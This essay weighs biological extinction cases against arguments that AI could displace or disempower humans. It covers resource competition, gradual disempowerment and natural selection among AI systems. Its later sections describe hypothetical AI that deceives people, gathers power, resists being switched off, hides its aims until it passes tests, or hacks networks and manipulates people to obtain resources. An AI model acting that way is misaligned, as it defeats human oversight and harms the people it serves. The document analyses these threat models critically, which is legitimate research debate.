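Predators do so much damage partly because their victims don't recognise them. *Knocking on Heaven's Door* calls this naïveté, meaning that a species lacks any effective defence because it did not evolve alongside the predator. Another reason is that many predators can eat something else. A rat or a cat lives on whatever is common and goes on eating the rare bird whenever it finds one. In the wild, a hunter that depends on a single prey species usually becomes scarce before it has caught the last few. This did not happen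 when Gause put *Paramecium* in a tube with *Didinium*, a single-celled hunter. The *Didinium* ate all of them and then starved.

Native species are much less dangerous than introduced ones. Blackburn and colleagues found 126 extinctions that the Red List attributes to introduced species alone, and none that it attributes to native species alone. If AI systems resemble either group, they resemble introduced species, because humans have no evolutionary experience of AI. This seems to me a better reason for worry than anything in the record on competition, but it shows only that newcomers can be dangerous, and most introduced species do no serious harm.

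This evidence needs care for two reasons. First, competition may be slow. Trees live for centuries and seeds can lie in the soil for decades, so a plant population may be doomed long before it disappears. Ecologists call this delay an extinction debt. Peh and Bird cite studies in which invading plants reduced the number of seeds that native plants produced or had in the soil, and they think it is unclear whether competitors cause fewer extinctions or just take longer. That weakens the claim that competition is safe, but extinctions that have not been observed are still not evidence for the competition version.

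The other reason is that recent extinctions have been concentrated on islands. Since 1500, 3.12 per cent of land vertebrates that live only on islands have gone extinct, compared with 0.30 per cent of other land vertebrates, according to *Global patterns and drivers of extinction risk in island endemic terrestrial vertebrates*. Wiens and Saban (2025), in *Recent extinctions of plant and animal genera are rare, localized, and decelerated*, found that 76 per cent of the genera lost in that period lived only on islands, and they warn against extending the island pattern to the mainland without careful justification. Unlike Partula snails, which are confined to islands, humans live almost everywhere.

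### Moravec and the mammals of South America

In *Robot* (1999), Hans Moravec wrote that "Biological species almost never survive encounters with superior competitors". His example was South America, which was an island continent until the isthmus of Panama joined it to North America. By his account, it was full of marsupials, and northern placental mammals with slightly better metabolisms, reproductive systems and nervous systems eliminated almost all of them within a few thousand years. He expected robots to do the same to people in a completely free market, because robot industries would bid up the price of matter, energy and space until humans could no longer afford to live. Taxes and other government action might delay this.

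The meeting of the two faunas, which biologists call the Great American Biotic Interchange, was lopsided. According to *In the Wake of Invasion*, more than half of the mammal genera now living in South America descend from northern immigrants, while only about 10 per cent of North American genera have southern ancestors.

However, Moravec's timing is badly wrong. Ground sloths had reached North America by about 9 million years ago, and a relative of the raccoon had reached South America by about 7.3 million years ago. The main exchange began about 2.7 million years ago. *Reviewing the Great American Biotic Interchange* also describes evidence that environmental changes helped trigger the movements, so the land bridge is only part of the explanation.

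South America's native mammals included placentals, such as sloths, armadillos and hoofed mammals, as well as marsupials. Many of the marsupials also survived. South America still has about a hundred species of opossum, and one has spread through North America as far as Canada.

*Disproportionate extinction of South American mammals drove the asymmetry* (Carrillo, Faurby and colleagues, 2020) used the fossil record to test why the exchange was so uneven. The imbalance came mainly from extinctions among the southern mammals, which left fewer of them to move north. So Moravec was right that the southern mammals suffered more. The evidence did not support another possible explanation, that northern mammals had split into more new species after they arrived.

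The finding does not show that competition was responsible. Juan Carrillo, the lead author, told Azar (2020) that calling the southern mammals less competitive oversimplified something much more complex. Carrillo says in *The puzzling history of South American mammals* that why they disappeared remains an open question. Predation is one possible cause. Northern carnivores may have been more efficient hunters, perhaps because they had more specialised teeth or larger brains, and many southern animals may have been unable to cope with them. If so, intelligence may have helped, but by making carnivores better at catching prey.

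The best test of competition is a case where two groups lived in the same way. South America's large predators, the sparassodonts, were relatives of marsupials, and one of them had sabre teeth much like those of the northern cats. *No evidence for niche competition*, a 2024 study, found no support for the textbook view that this species died out through competitive exclusion. Sparassodonts did die out faster while northern carnivores were arriving, so the newcomers may have contributed in some other way.

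Moravec's general claim that inferior species do not survive superior ones holds only if "superior" means able to exclude others. The claim is then true by definition, and doesn't show how often one species can exclude another. If "superior" means better at gathering resources or reproducing, the plants of North America and the oceanic islands provide thousands of counterexamples, at least so far.

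### Large mammals and the arrival of people

Humans have a far worse record than most competitors. At least 351 mammal species have died out in the past 126,000 years, only 80 of them after 1500, according to *The past and future human impact on mammalian diversity*. Many of the earlier losses were large animals, such as mammoths, ground sloths and giant kangaroos. Anthony Barnosky, Paul Koch and colleagues compared extinctions across the continents in *Assessing the Causes of Late Pleistocene Extinctions on the Continents* (2004), counting genera of mammals weighing more than 44 kilograms.

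| Continent | Genera lost | Earlier experience of humans |
|---|---|---|
| Africa | 18% | Humans evolved there |
| Eurasia | 36% | Human relatives for more than a million years |
| North America | 72% | None |
| South America | 83% | None |
| Australia | 88% | None |

Researchers have argued for decades about how much of this was due to people and how much to the climate. In the Americas, many of the losses fell near the end of the last ice age, when temperatures swung sharply and grasslands turned into forest or tundra. Mathew Stewart, Christopher Carleton and Huw Groucutt (2021) found that declines of large animals in North America matched changes in temperature but not estimates of human numbers. In Australia the dates are uncertain, and archaeologists have found very little direct evidence of hunting.

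Two facts weaken the case against people as the main cause. The same animals had already survived many earlier swings between cold and warm periods, and the losses came at different times in different places, usually after people arrived. Mammoths lasted on Wrangel Island, off Siberia, until about 4,000 years ago, thousands of years after they had disappeared from the mainland. Moa, the giant flightless birds of New Zealand, died out within about two centuries of Polynesians settling there around 1300. *The past and future human impact on mammalian diversity* found that human population size predicted the timing of mammal extinctions with 96 per cent accuracy, while climate did no better than chance. I think people caused most of the losses, with climate contributing in the north, but how much each contributed on any one continent is still uncertain.

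Large mammals breed slowly, so hunters could drive them extinct by killing slightly more each year than the herd could replace. Suppose a herd of 10,000 could grow by at most 3 per cent a year and hunters killed 4 per cent. The herd would shrink by about 1 per cent a year, or roughly a fifth in a human generation. After 700 years, fewer than ten animals would be left.

Differences in human intelligence don't easily explain why some continents lost more species than others. Africa lost the smallest share of its large mammals, though people there were as intelligent as people in Australia. A common explanation is that African animals had learned or evolved to avoid humans over their long history with us and our ancestors, while animals elsewhere had not. Someone defending the superior-intelligence argument can fairly reply that intelligence explains why humans were dangerous at all, and that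 unfamiliarity with humans explains only why some animals suffered more. Even so, the outcome depended on the animals as well as the humans, and a weaker species with time to adjust to a cleverer one often survived.

### Neanderthals

Neanderthals are the closest thing to a case of one intelligent human species replacing another. They disappeared from Europe about 40,000 years ago, after overlapping with modern humans there for thousands of years. Their brains were about as large as ours, and they made complex tools, used fire and hunted big animals. Archaeologists disagree about whether modern humans were individually more intelligent.

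William Gilpin, Marcus Feldman and Kenichi Aoki (2016) added culture to equations like Lotka and Volterra's to model how modern humans might have replaced Neanderthals. In their model, a group with more advanced culture competes better, and a larger population can sustain more culture. A small group of modern humans could then replace a larger Neanderthal population if its cultural lead was big enough, because each gain in numbers would also widen the lead. This result does not require a difference in intelligence, although such a difference could have produced the cultural lead.

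Other researchers doubt that Neanderthals needed a superior rival to die out. In 2019, Krist Vaesen and colleagues simulated small, scattered Neanderthal populations and found that inbreeding, difficulty finding mates and bad luck could have been enough to end them within 10,000 years. Climate may have made things worse. Neanderthals also left descendants, since most people outside Africa get about 2 per cent of their DNA from them, so part of what looks like extinction was absorption into a larger population. Several other explanations fit the case just as well as the argument that more intelligent species drive less intelligent ones extinct.

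### Extinctions without intelligence

In the Late Devonian, roughly 380 to 360 million years ago, the oceans lost much of their life, including most of the great reefs. Plants may have been responsible. On this hypothesis, which Thomas Algeo and Stephen Scheckler developed in the 1990s, the damage came about in these steps:

1. Plants on land grew into trees with deep roots.
2. The roots broke up rock and formed soil, which released nutrients such as phosphorus.
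3. Rivers washed the nutrients into the sea, where they fed huge blooms of algae.
4. The algae died and rotted, which used up the oxygen that other sea life needed.

Plants also took carbon dioxide out of the air, which would have cooled the climate. The critics writing in Noema use this case to argue that intelligence does not decide extinctions, and it is a good example if the hypothesis is right. But volcanic eruptions are another possible cause, and *Forty years later*, a review of the great mass extinctions, cautions that gaps in the rocks make it hard to establish the pattern of many of these events.

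The amphibian chytrid fungus, *Batrachochytrium dendrobatidis*, infects the skin, which frogs use to take in water and salts, and a heavy infection can stop the heart. The trade in live amphibians helped spread it around the world. Ben Scheele and colleagues estimated in 2019 that it had contributed to the decline of at least 501 amphibian species, 90 of which had probably died out. Max Lambert and colleagues (2020) objected that they could not reproduce the estimate from the data, so the exact figures are in doubt, but few biologists doubt that the fungus has caused extinctions. It can wipe out a rare frog because it also lives on species that tolerate it, just as cats can wipe out an island bird because they also eat other prey.

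Trees and fungi have no intentions, so these cases support the side-effect version and undermine the superior-intelligence one. Something that understands nothing can still destroy the conditions that others live in. But plants would have needed millions of years to do it, and the fungus needed human traders to carry it across the oceans.

### What intelligence added

Humans have driven far more species extinct than any other single species is known to have, and intelligence is part of the reason. It gave them new tools. A lion has only its teeth and claws, but people with spears could kill mammoths, and people with ships could reach animals that had never met a hunter. Tools also create new kinds of side effects. In the North Pacific, hunters killed sea otters for their fur. The sea urchins that the otters had been eating then multiplied and largely destroyed the kelp that Steller's sea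 cow ate, as Blackburn and colleagues recount. Sailors also killed the sea cows for meat, and the species was extinct within about 30 years of Europeans first describing it.

Human methods also change faster than animals can evolve. When a predator evolves to run faster, its prey have many generations to become faster too. A better spear or trap can spread among people within a few decades, which is only one or two elephant generations. This may be why experience of humans helped African animals more than it could have helped a species that first met people who already had good weapons.

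People can also enter almost any habitat. Wild animals often survive in places where a competitor or predator cannot follow, much as one species in Gause's tube survived on food that the other left alone. But people used clothing, fire and boats to spread from the tropics to the Arctic and remote islands, and they took rats, cats and diseases with them. Because their diet was varied, they could run out of one animal and still hunt the next.

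All of this came from culture that many people built up over a long time. People with brains much like ours lived in Africa for well over 100,000 years before people reached the Americas. A defender of the gorilla comparison can answer that only a very intelligent species could have built that culture, and that a superintelligence might do the equivalent in years or less. That is possible, but it makes intelligence an early step in the explanation, and the later steps need their own evidence. For AI, that means evidence about what a system can build or control, how quickly an improvement in one copy reaches the others, and whether the system could get at everything humans need.

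## Do humans and AI compete for what humans need to live?

AI systems run on chips that people make and power that people supply. Blake Richards, Blaise Agüera y Arcas, Guillaume Lajoie and Dhanya Sridhar, the four AI researchers who wrote the Noema essay, regard this dependence as a strong reason to doubt that AI could do to humans what humans have done to other species. They argue as follows:

1. When one species drives another extinct, it does so by competing with it for resources, by hunting or over-consuming it, or by changing the climate or habitat it lives in.
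2. AI does not compete with people for resources, because people provide its energy, raw materials, chips and networks.
3. AI cannot physically hunt people. It could kill large numbers if it controlled weapons of mass destruction, but people would first have to build such systems.
4. AI's effect on the climate is up to people, since data centres do not build themselves.
5. A superintelligence would see that it needs people and try to preserve them. Mutualism, a relationship that benefits both species, is therefore likelier than conflict.

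The four do not rule out extinction. They write that a superintelligence might decide humans were superfluous if mining, shipping, power stations, chip factories and data-centre construction all ran without people. They expect the transition to such an economy to be long, with many points at which people could stop it.

The list in the first step leaves out disease, a fairly rare cause of extinction, though the chytrid fungus has wiped out some frog species. An engineered virus would be the nearest equivalent for AI. The essay mentions biological weapons, but only as something governments might build and hand over.

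Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, answer that a superintelligence would not have to wait for anyone to hand things over. It could make money on financial markets, persuade people with convincing messages or fake identities, and break into networks, including laboratory and military ones. But most of these methods work through people. An AI that made a fortune trading shares, for example, would still have to pay someone to build its power station. The reply doesn't show that AI could do without human labour, but it gives reason to doubt that people could withhold that labour from a superintelligence.

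### What data centres take now

The Noema article called the emissions from training and running AI "minuscule" in 2023. Data centres still use a small share of the world's energy. The International Energy Agency estimated in *Energy and AI* (2025) that they used about 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, or 1.5 per cent of the world's total, and projected about 945 terawatt-hours for 2030. Interpolating between those figures at a steady growth rate gives an estimate of around 550 terawatt-hours for 2026, a little under 2 per cent. AI accounts for only part of this, because data centres also store photographs, stream films and process payments.

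The essay's other reassurance about energy, that a company needs to train a general-purpose model only once before adapting it to many tasks, has held up less well. Companies keep training new models, and running them for millions of users takes power every day.

The strain is local, because data centres cluster. In Ireland they used 22 per cent of metered electricity in 2024, according to the country's Central Statistics Office, and the grid operator had by then largely stopped connecting new ones around Dublin. PJM runs the grid for all or part of 13 American states and Washington, DC, and its independent market monitor attributed most of a steep rise in capacity costs for 2025–26 to data centres. Data centres have also led to disputes over land. In 2025 a Virginia judge voided the rezoning for a huge data-centre complex beside the Manassas battlefield after local residents sued.

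In each of these cases, people who want power and land for computing compete with people who want them for something else. Humans and AI are not competing directly, as two species of *Paramecium* in a tube compete for bacteria. Biofuel is a closer parallel. More than a third of American maize goes into making ethanol, and drivers can outbid people who need grain to eat, though few would describe this as cars competing with humans for food. The second step is therefore right about AI today, but for a poor reason. AI takes little that people need because it is still a small part of the economy. The fact that people supply its resources does not in itself protect humans, since the people who supply a resource may not be the ones who go without it.

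### How many people AI still needs

The fifth step depends on AI's need for people, which could shrink. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a debate in the magazine Asterisk, Ajeya Cotra and the technology journalist Timothy B. Lee discuss when that need might disappear. Cotra now works at METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. She calls AI self-sufficient if it could maintain itself and keep growing after every human had died. It would have to run power stations, mine quartz, turn it into silicon, etch the silicon into chips and repair the robots doing this work.

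Cotra thinks such AI is more likely than not within ten years. Lee puts the chance at less than 10 per cent within 20 years. His median estimate is 50 years, and he gives a 10 to 20 per cent chance that it never happens.

Machines already do a great deal of the physical work. In Western Australia, Rio Tinto runs driverless trucks and trains at its iron ore mines and supervises them from Perth, about 1,500 kilometres away. In a modern chip factory, overhead carriers move silicon wafers between machines. But mechanics still service the trucks, and TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, employs around 80,000 people. Builders and electricians put up data centres largely by hand. The world's factories had about 4.7 million industrial robots in 2024, according to the International Federation of Robotics, while the human workforce was roughly 3.5 billion.

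The Noema essay predicted that robotics would keep lagging behind AI because machines can't be copied instantly the way programs can. Cotra thinks poor control software holds robots back more than poor hardware does. She says manufacturers already make thousands or tens of thousands of humanoid robots a year, but these are not very useful yet. If she is right about the cause, better AI would make existing robots more useful, and robotics could catch up quickly.

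Lee doubts it. A human hand has a dense array of touch sensors and can pick up an object without crushing it, which is harder for robots than dancing. A human body can also work for decades and heals when it is cut, whereas a prototype robot might run for an hour or two on a battery and need repairs after a few days. He cites Starship's small delivery robots, which seemed ready to spread everywhere when he wrote about them six years earlier. The robots worked and the company has grown a lot since, but they are still absent from most pavements.

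Humans also have knowledge that nobody has written down. Lee thinks that if all the workers in the world's chip factories vanished and left the machines and textbooks behind, restarting the factories could take decades. Cotra replies that companies will train AI on this knowledge because it is profitable, and that a sufficiently capable system could work out the rest by trial and error. Her reply is stronger for chip factories, where a shortage of skilled workers is expensive, than for the thousands of minor suppliers they rely on. She expects general-purpose robots to take over the suppliers' work.

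Lee expects specialised machines to do 95 to 99 per cent of each job, while people load parts, climb telephone poles and crawl under floors to connect cables. These tasks are scattered across the world, so people would have to be at each site, such as a mine in Chile. His forecast seems the more convincing one for the next decade, because self-driving cars took years to get from handling 99 per cent of situations to working without a driver. It is less convincing for the next 50 years. Cotra also mentions a route without humanoid robots, in which a superintelligence directs laboratory research that produces tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. Lee doesn't rule this out, but he thinks it could take decades.

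### Whom dependence protects

Cotra guesses that today's AI systems need tens of millions of people to keep them running, which is about one per cent of humanity or less. An AI restrained only by self-interest would have a reason to keep those people alive but no obvious reason to keep the rest alive.

The true number must be higher than a count of miners and engineers, because they need food, doctors and schools, and the people who provide these need others in turn. Clara Collier, who moderated the debate, asked how anyone could separate the industries that support AI from the rest of the economy, and nobody had a precise answer. For now, as the Noema article argues, an AI that killed most of humanity would very probably wreck its own supply of chips and spare parts.

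But even full dependence would not guarantee mutualism. They compare AI's need for people with people's need for the plants that produce oxygen. Humans have nevertheless cleared about a third of the world's forests, because they need enough plants in total but can do without most particular ones. People can also be useful without having any power. Lee imagines a society in which an AI makes all the important decisions and people wear cameras and earpieces that tell them what to do. He thinks this could become technically possible a decade or more before robots can replace human bodies, though he hopes nobody would put up with it.

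Dependence restrains a party only if it understands that it is dependent and can hold back. The predator *Didinium* in Gause's experiments could do neither, so it ate all its prey and starved. A superintelligence would presumably foresee such a simple outcome, but a less capable system might not. A thousand systems working for rival companies might also use up what they depend on, because each could rely on the others to leave enough behind.

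The need for a species can also end. The United States had about 26 million horses and mules around 1915, when farms and cities depended heavily on them. By 1960, after tractors and lorries had taken over their work, about 3 million were left. The number fell because owners bred fewer of them, not because people had turned against horses.

### When an economy heats the planet

Whether or not an automated economy needed anything humans have, it could harm them by changing the conditions they live in, much as the human economy harms polar bears.

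The AI researcher Andrew Critch described such an economy in 2021. In his scenario, automated companies trade mostly with one another, and their growth gradually uses up or pollutes things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) discusses this scenario as one way a slow loss of human influence could become fatal. As with the melting sea ice, many actors together cause harm that none of them intends.

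Waste heat shows how much growth this could take. Nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat, however cleanly they produced it. The steps below are arithmetic, with no forecast in them:

1. The world used 592 exajoules of energy in 2024, according to the Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy* (2025). That is an average of 19 terawatts, or roughly 20.
2. Spread over Earth's 510 million square kilometres, 20 terawatts comes to 0.04 watts per square metre.
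3. A hundred times as much would be about 4 watts per square metre.
4. Doubling the carbon dioxide in the air traps about 3.9 watts per square metre, according to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC, 2021), and would eventually warm the planet by about 3 °C.

A hundredfold rise in energy use would therefore heat the planet about as much as doubling carbon dioxide would, on top of any earlier warming from greenhouse gases. How soon that could happen depends almost entirely on how fast energy use grows.

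| Growth in energy use per year | Time to double | Time to grow 100-fold | Time to grow 1,000-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 35 years | 233 years | 349 years |
| 10% | 7 years | 48 years | 72 years |
| 30% | 2.6 years | 18 years | 26 years |

World energy use grew by about 2 per cent in 2024. Some forecasters define "explosive" economic growth as 30 per cent a year, and in 2021 Tom Davidson, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, examined whether advanced AI could cause it. Economic output usually grows faster than energy use, however, because machines become more efficient.

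For energy use to grow by 30 per cent a year for 18 years, factories would have to double the world's stock of power stations, and of the machines that use the power, about every two and a half years. People could not build that fast, so machines would have to do most of the work, including making more machines. Solar power has doubled roughly every three years, but it started from almost nothing and could draw materials and labour from a much larger economy, whereas here the whole economy would have to keep up.

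The energy would also have to come from a source that adds heat, such as nuclear fission or fusion. Fossil fuels add heat too, but their carbon dioxide would become a disaster well before their heat did. Solar panels on the ground add much less, because the land beneath them would have absorbed most of that sunlight anyway, but they take up land. If a square metre of panel yields 40 watts averaged over day and night, 2,000 terawatts would take 50 million square kilometres, about a third of all land and slightly more than the world now uses for crops and grazing. An economy that avoided waste heat this way would compete with people for land. It could avoid both problems by moving into space, since machines don't need air, or by growing less.

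Three degrees of warming would be a calamity for many countries, but it would not remove anything people need from the whole planet. A thousandfold rise might, because it would release about 39 watts per square metre, a sixth of the sunlight that Earth absorbs. Earth would have to warm by roughly 10 °C to radiate that much extra heat into space, and feedbacks such as additional water vapour would raise that figure. At 30 per cent growth a year, the thousandfold rise would come only nine years after the hundredfold one.

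After ten years of such growth, waste heat would be only about 0.5 watts per square metre, a fifth of the warming effect that the IPCC attributed to human activity in 2019. It would then rise sevenfold in less than eight years. Waste heat does not build up in the air as carbon dioxide does. A power station's heat stops when it shuts down, although the oceans would take much longer to cool.

An automated economy would have some reason to avoid a hotter planet, since computers need cooling too, but a data centre can run in places where wheat cannot grow. The arithmetic shows that the side-effect argument requires no exotic technology, only growth that continues after it has started to harm people. It does not show that anyone will choose to grow this fast for this long, and whether growth would continue despite the harm depends on who is in charge.

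### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues describe how people might lose power without anyone taking it from them. David Krueger, who made the competition argument in New Scientist, is one of the six authors. Their central idea is that institutions serve people partly because they need people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, soldiers, officials and enough public consent to govern. If AI could fill most of these roles, institutions would lose much of their reason to look after humans.

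The process could go like this:

1. AI does more and more jobs better or more cheaply than people. A company that refuses to use it loses business to one that does.
2. Wages make up a smaller share of income, so people have less to spend, and companies have less reason to make what people want.
3. Governments raise more of their money from AI companies and less from people's pay. They can also run offices, police forces and armies with fewer humans, so they lose less by ignoring citizens.
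4. AI produces more of what people read and watch and becomes company for many of them. Ideas can then spread even if they are bad for the people who hold them.
5. Each change makes the others harder to reverse. Voters might demand laws to protect human jobs, for example, but companies that had grown rich by replacing workers could pay for campaigns against those laws.

Unlike the superior-intelligence version of the extinction argument, this account doesn't require any AI to want power. It is closer to the competition version, and it adds a step that Moravec's forecast needed. Robot industries could price people out of what they need only if people's incomes failed to keep up with prices, which might happen here because wages fall.

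The best evidence comes from states that depend on oil income. Political scientists call them rentier states because their governments collect income from a resource and rely less on taxing citizens. In 2001 Michael Ross compared 113 countries and found that oil wealth tended to make governments less democratic. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo disputed this in 2011, after following countries over many decades and finding no general tendency for oil to cause or sustain dictatorship. Norway was a settled democracy long before it found oil and has remained one.

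Rentier states also show that a government can look after people whose labour it hardly needs. Kuwait's citizens pay no income tax and receive generous public services, while the foreign workers who do most of the country's labour are treated much worse. This is hard to reconcile with a theory in which people do well because someone needs their work, since Kuwaitis do well because they are citizens. But Kuwait's rulers, police and soldiers are all human, so we can learn little from Kuwait about a state that could manage without people altogether.

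### Ownership, votes and law

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the paper, contains the most direct objection, which is that people may stop earning wages but will still own the companies, land and machines. If AI systems earn nothing, all the income goes to human owners. If they earn wages, governments could tax those wages at more than 50 per cent, or competition could drive them down to the cost of running the computers, because anyone can add more computers. People would still have the money, so the economy would still produce what they want.

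This is a good answer to the claim that all humans would lose influence, but a much weaker one for most individuals, because few people own enough to live on. The notes themselves predict an extreme concentration of wealth and power among a few people. They estimate that everyone losing power, even though AI systems do what their makers intend, is about a tenth as likely as either that concentration or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. The leaders of a few governments and companies would have truthful AI advisers, a strong interest in keeping control, and few others to reach agreement with.

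Kulveit and colleagues cite the AI researcher Beren Millidge, who argued that owning capital would not prevent disempowerment, because owners who cannot understand what their companies do have to trust whoever runs them. The British aristocracy owned most of the country's land when industry began to overtake farming, and it gradually lost its political dominance to people who had made their money in other ways. Many aristocrats still lived very comfortably, so the example supports Millidge's point about power but not the idea that losing power leads to ruin.

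Ownership also depends on law. A share has value because courts will enforce the owner's claim and the police will obey the courts. Similarly, a government that loses an election leaves office partly because its soldiers and officials would refuse to keep it there. A government with automated soldiers and officials might not face that refusal. Much would then depend on whom those systems obeyed and who wrote their rules. Citizens could settle both questions while governments still need their cooperation. A country could also give its people shares in AI companies, on the same principle as Alaska, which has paid its residents a yearly dividend from oil wealth since 1982, whether or not they work.

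Kulveit and colleagues doubt that one institution would keep another in check, because they expect the same pressures to weaken all of them. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, thinks they have considered only half of the process. In their account, every feedback makes the loss of control worse, and society slides towards disaster almost unopposed. He expects people to interpret what is happening to them, organise and fight back, which could make the trend branch or reverse. He also thinks the expectation of advanced AI could set off serious social conflict before the technology arrives. This makes a smooth decline less likely, but people might still lose, and the conflict could itself do great damage.

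The notes also include a request for a concrete example, beyond a general pressure to compete, of an activity that would harm people badly and that companies or states would have a strong incentive to pursue, such as heavy pollution or giving up food production. Growth in energy use could be an example, since each company or country gains from using more power while the heat affects everyone. The few people who owned the machines could afford cooled buildings and expensive food, so they would be among the last to suffer from the heat.

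## Does natural selection act on AI systems as it does on organisms?

Gradual disempowerment does not require anyone to build an AI that puts itself first, but the selection version of the extinction argument gives a reason to expect such AI anyway. If some AI systems leave more copies than others, the traits that helped them do so will spread, even if nobody wanted those traits. The argument therefore depends on whether natural selection can act on AI systems and which traits it would favour.

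### What natural selection needs

The geneticist Richard Lewontin set out the usual conditions in 1970:

1. Individuals in a population differ from one another (variation).
2. Offspring tend to resemble their parents (heredity).
3. Some variants leave more offspring than others (differential reproduction).

The list does not mention genes or living things, and Darwin himself thought that languages evolved in much the same way. The Price equation, which George Price published in the same year, describes how far a trait will shift:

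Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄ + E(wΔz) / w̄

Here z is how much of a trait an individual has, z̄ is the population's average, and Δz̄ is the change in that average from one generation to the next. An individual leaves w offspring, and the average number is w̄. The first term is the effect of selection. Its covariance, Cov(w, z), is positive when individuals with more of the trait leave more offspring. The second term covers everything that changes a trait on its way from parent to offspring. In that term, Δz is the difference in the trait between an individual and its offspring, and E means the average over all the parents.

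Suppose two chatbots score 2 and 6 on a scale of how much they flatter people, an average of 4. Users like flattery, so developers base three new chatbots on the higher scorer and one on the other. The covariance is 2 and the average number of offspring is 2, so selection adds 2/2, or one point. If the new chatbots score the same as their parents, the average rises to 5. If the developers also retrain each new chatbot to score two points lower than its parent, the second term is −2 and the average falls to 3, even though the more flattering chatbot still has more descendants.

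The second term is often small in animals, because a parent cannot redesign its young, but it can be large in AI. Much of the dispute about selection and AI is about whether selfish systems would leave more descendants (the first term) and whether developers could correct for that (the second).

### Copies, parents and deaths

A language model is a very large file of numbers and the software that runs it. A company may run thousands of copies of one model at once, but the copies are identical, so selection cannot favor one over another. Cells copying their DNA make at most about one error in ten billion letters per generation, according to *The Selfish Machine?* by the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich, and those rare errors supply much of the variation in living things. Computers copy files almost perfectly, so variation among AI systems comes mostly from people who change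 them on purpose.

A model adapted from another has an obvious parent, but one trained from scratch does not, since it shares none of its predecessor's weights. Hendrycks, in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), still sees heredity in the second case, because developers reuse designs, data and training methods that worked, and the Price equation needs only some similarity between one version and the next. But developers also borrow from competitors, so a model can have many parents across several companies. Boudry and Friederich think natural selection applies less as lines of descent mix in this way. That seems too strong, because bacteria often swap genes between lineages and have evolved resistance to antibiotics partly by doing so.

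Death is harder to identify, because a company that retires a model usually stops running it but can keep the file and start it again years later. A retired model is therefore more like a stored seed than a dead animal.

Biologists disagree about whether this amounts to reproduction. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026), an outside assessment, concludes that modern AI meets the conditions for evolution because people copy models, the models vary, and people reuse the ones that perform well. Rainey (2026), in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, describes today's language models as persisting "without descent", since companies keep updating them but they do not reproduce independently. Both descriptions fit the facts, but they differ in how strictly they define reproduction. Under the looser definition AI systems evolve, but so do web browsers and cars, so meeting that definition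 is not enough reason to expect AI systems to become selfish.

### How competition could favour selfish AI

Hendrycks thinks AI systems will evolve into something more dangerous than browsers. His argument goes like this:

1. Companies and armed forces give AI more and more work because it is cheaper or better than people. After months without a mistake they drop the checks, which cost time and money.
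2. Users set different limits. One company instructs its AI never to break the law, and another instructs its AI only to avoid getting caught.
3. The AI with looser limits has more options, so it usually gets better results. Competitors copy it, and stricter systems lose ground.
4. AI systems that deceive people, gather power or make themselves hard to switch off also last longer and spread further.
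5. AI systems take over the design of new ones. Generations become very short, and the intentions of the first designers matter less and less.

Hendrycks concludes that the most influential AI systems will probably be selfish. Cooperation also evolves in nature, but mainly among relatives or between partners who can return a favour, and he doubts that an AI far more capable than humans would have either reason to cooperate with them.

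The third step depends on law enforcement. If regulators catch offenders often and fine them heavily, an AI that breaks the law does worse than one that obeys it. Hendrycks himself proposes regulation, along with other safeguards. The fifth step is also less certain than he suggests. He imagines several generations passing within minutes, but training a leading model takes weeks or months. Generations could be that short only for things that are quick to change, such as a model's instructions or the software around it.

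Hendrycks's definition of selfishness is a bigger problem. He calls an organism selfish if it spreads its own information at the expense of others, whatever its intentions. For example, the lancet liver fluke is a parasite that makes an ant climb a blade of grass, where a grazing animal will eat them both, and the fluke ends up in the animal's liver, where it needs to be. But Hendrycks also says that an AI is often being selfish when it automates somebody's job. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), a later work that draws on his paper, extends the term to an AI that helps people build more intelligent systems which happen to be harder to understand.

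By that standard, an AI can be selfish while doing exactly what its users asked. It may still take away people's jobs or control, and the definition draws attention to such harms. But doing a job well is not evidence that an AI would deceive anyone to stay switched on, so the spread of useful AI systems does not show that deceptive ones will spread.

Hendrycks gives web browsers as an example of evolution outside biology. Microsoft made Internet Explorer hard to avoid, for instance by preventing users from removing it. People nevertheless abandoned it because it was slow, unreliable and insecure, and Microsoft issued its final version in 2022. In this case, competition removed a product that served its users badly.

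### Domestication

In their 2025 reply to Hendrycks, Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions, but they think the conditions are too weak a basis for predicting which traits will evolve.

The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith pictures evolving populations as points in a "Darwinian space". Its dimensions include how accurately individuals copy themselves, whether small changes have small effects, and how far success depends on an individual's own features instead of luck. Animals that inherit small random changes from a few parents are close to one corner, where natural selection works in its purest form. Human societies that grow or shrink without clearly reproducing are further away. In this framework, AI development is also far from that corner, because developers borrow from one another, make big changes at once and, above all, choose deliberately what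 to keep.

That choice makes AI more like a domestic animal than a wild one. Breeders have made many kinds of dog meek and obedient by preventing aggressive dogs from breeding. This meets all of Lewontin's conditions, but it produces the opposite of selfishness. In biology, an animal counts as domesticated if people control its reproduction. House cats are only partly domesticated by this test, since most choose their own mates. AI is domesticated too, since people decide which models to develop and release, rather than leaving this to competition in the wild.

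Boudry and Friederich caution that domestication does not guarantee safety. People have bred some dogs to fight, and an army could develop AI systems to kill. Boudry and Friederich also consider whether competing companies would breed dangerous AI by accident, and they point to aviation, which became safer while airlines competed. After the bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie in 1988 exposed failures in the airline's security, the legal costs contributed to its bankruptcy.

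Aviation supports their claim that competition need not erode safety. But it is an easy case, because crashes are obvious and kill the airline's own customers. A flaw in an AI system might go unnoticed for years, or harm people who never chose to use the system. Customers may even prefer the harmful trait, as with the flattering chatbots.

An AI that understood how people were selecting it might also hide its real aims until it had passed their tests. Boudry and Friederich reply that this is circular as an argument about evolution, because the AI would already have to be selfish. They are right that natural selection wouldn't explain the origin of the selfishness, but it could come from something else, such as training, and selection might then preserve it.

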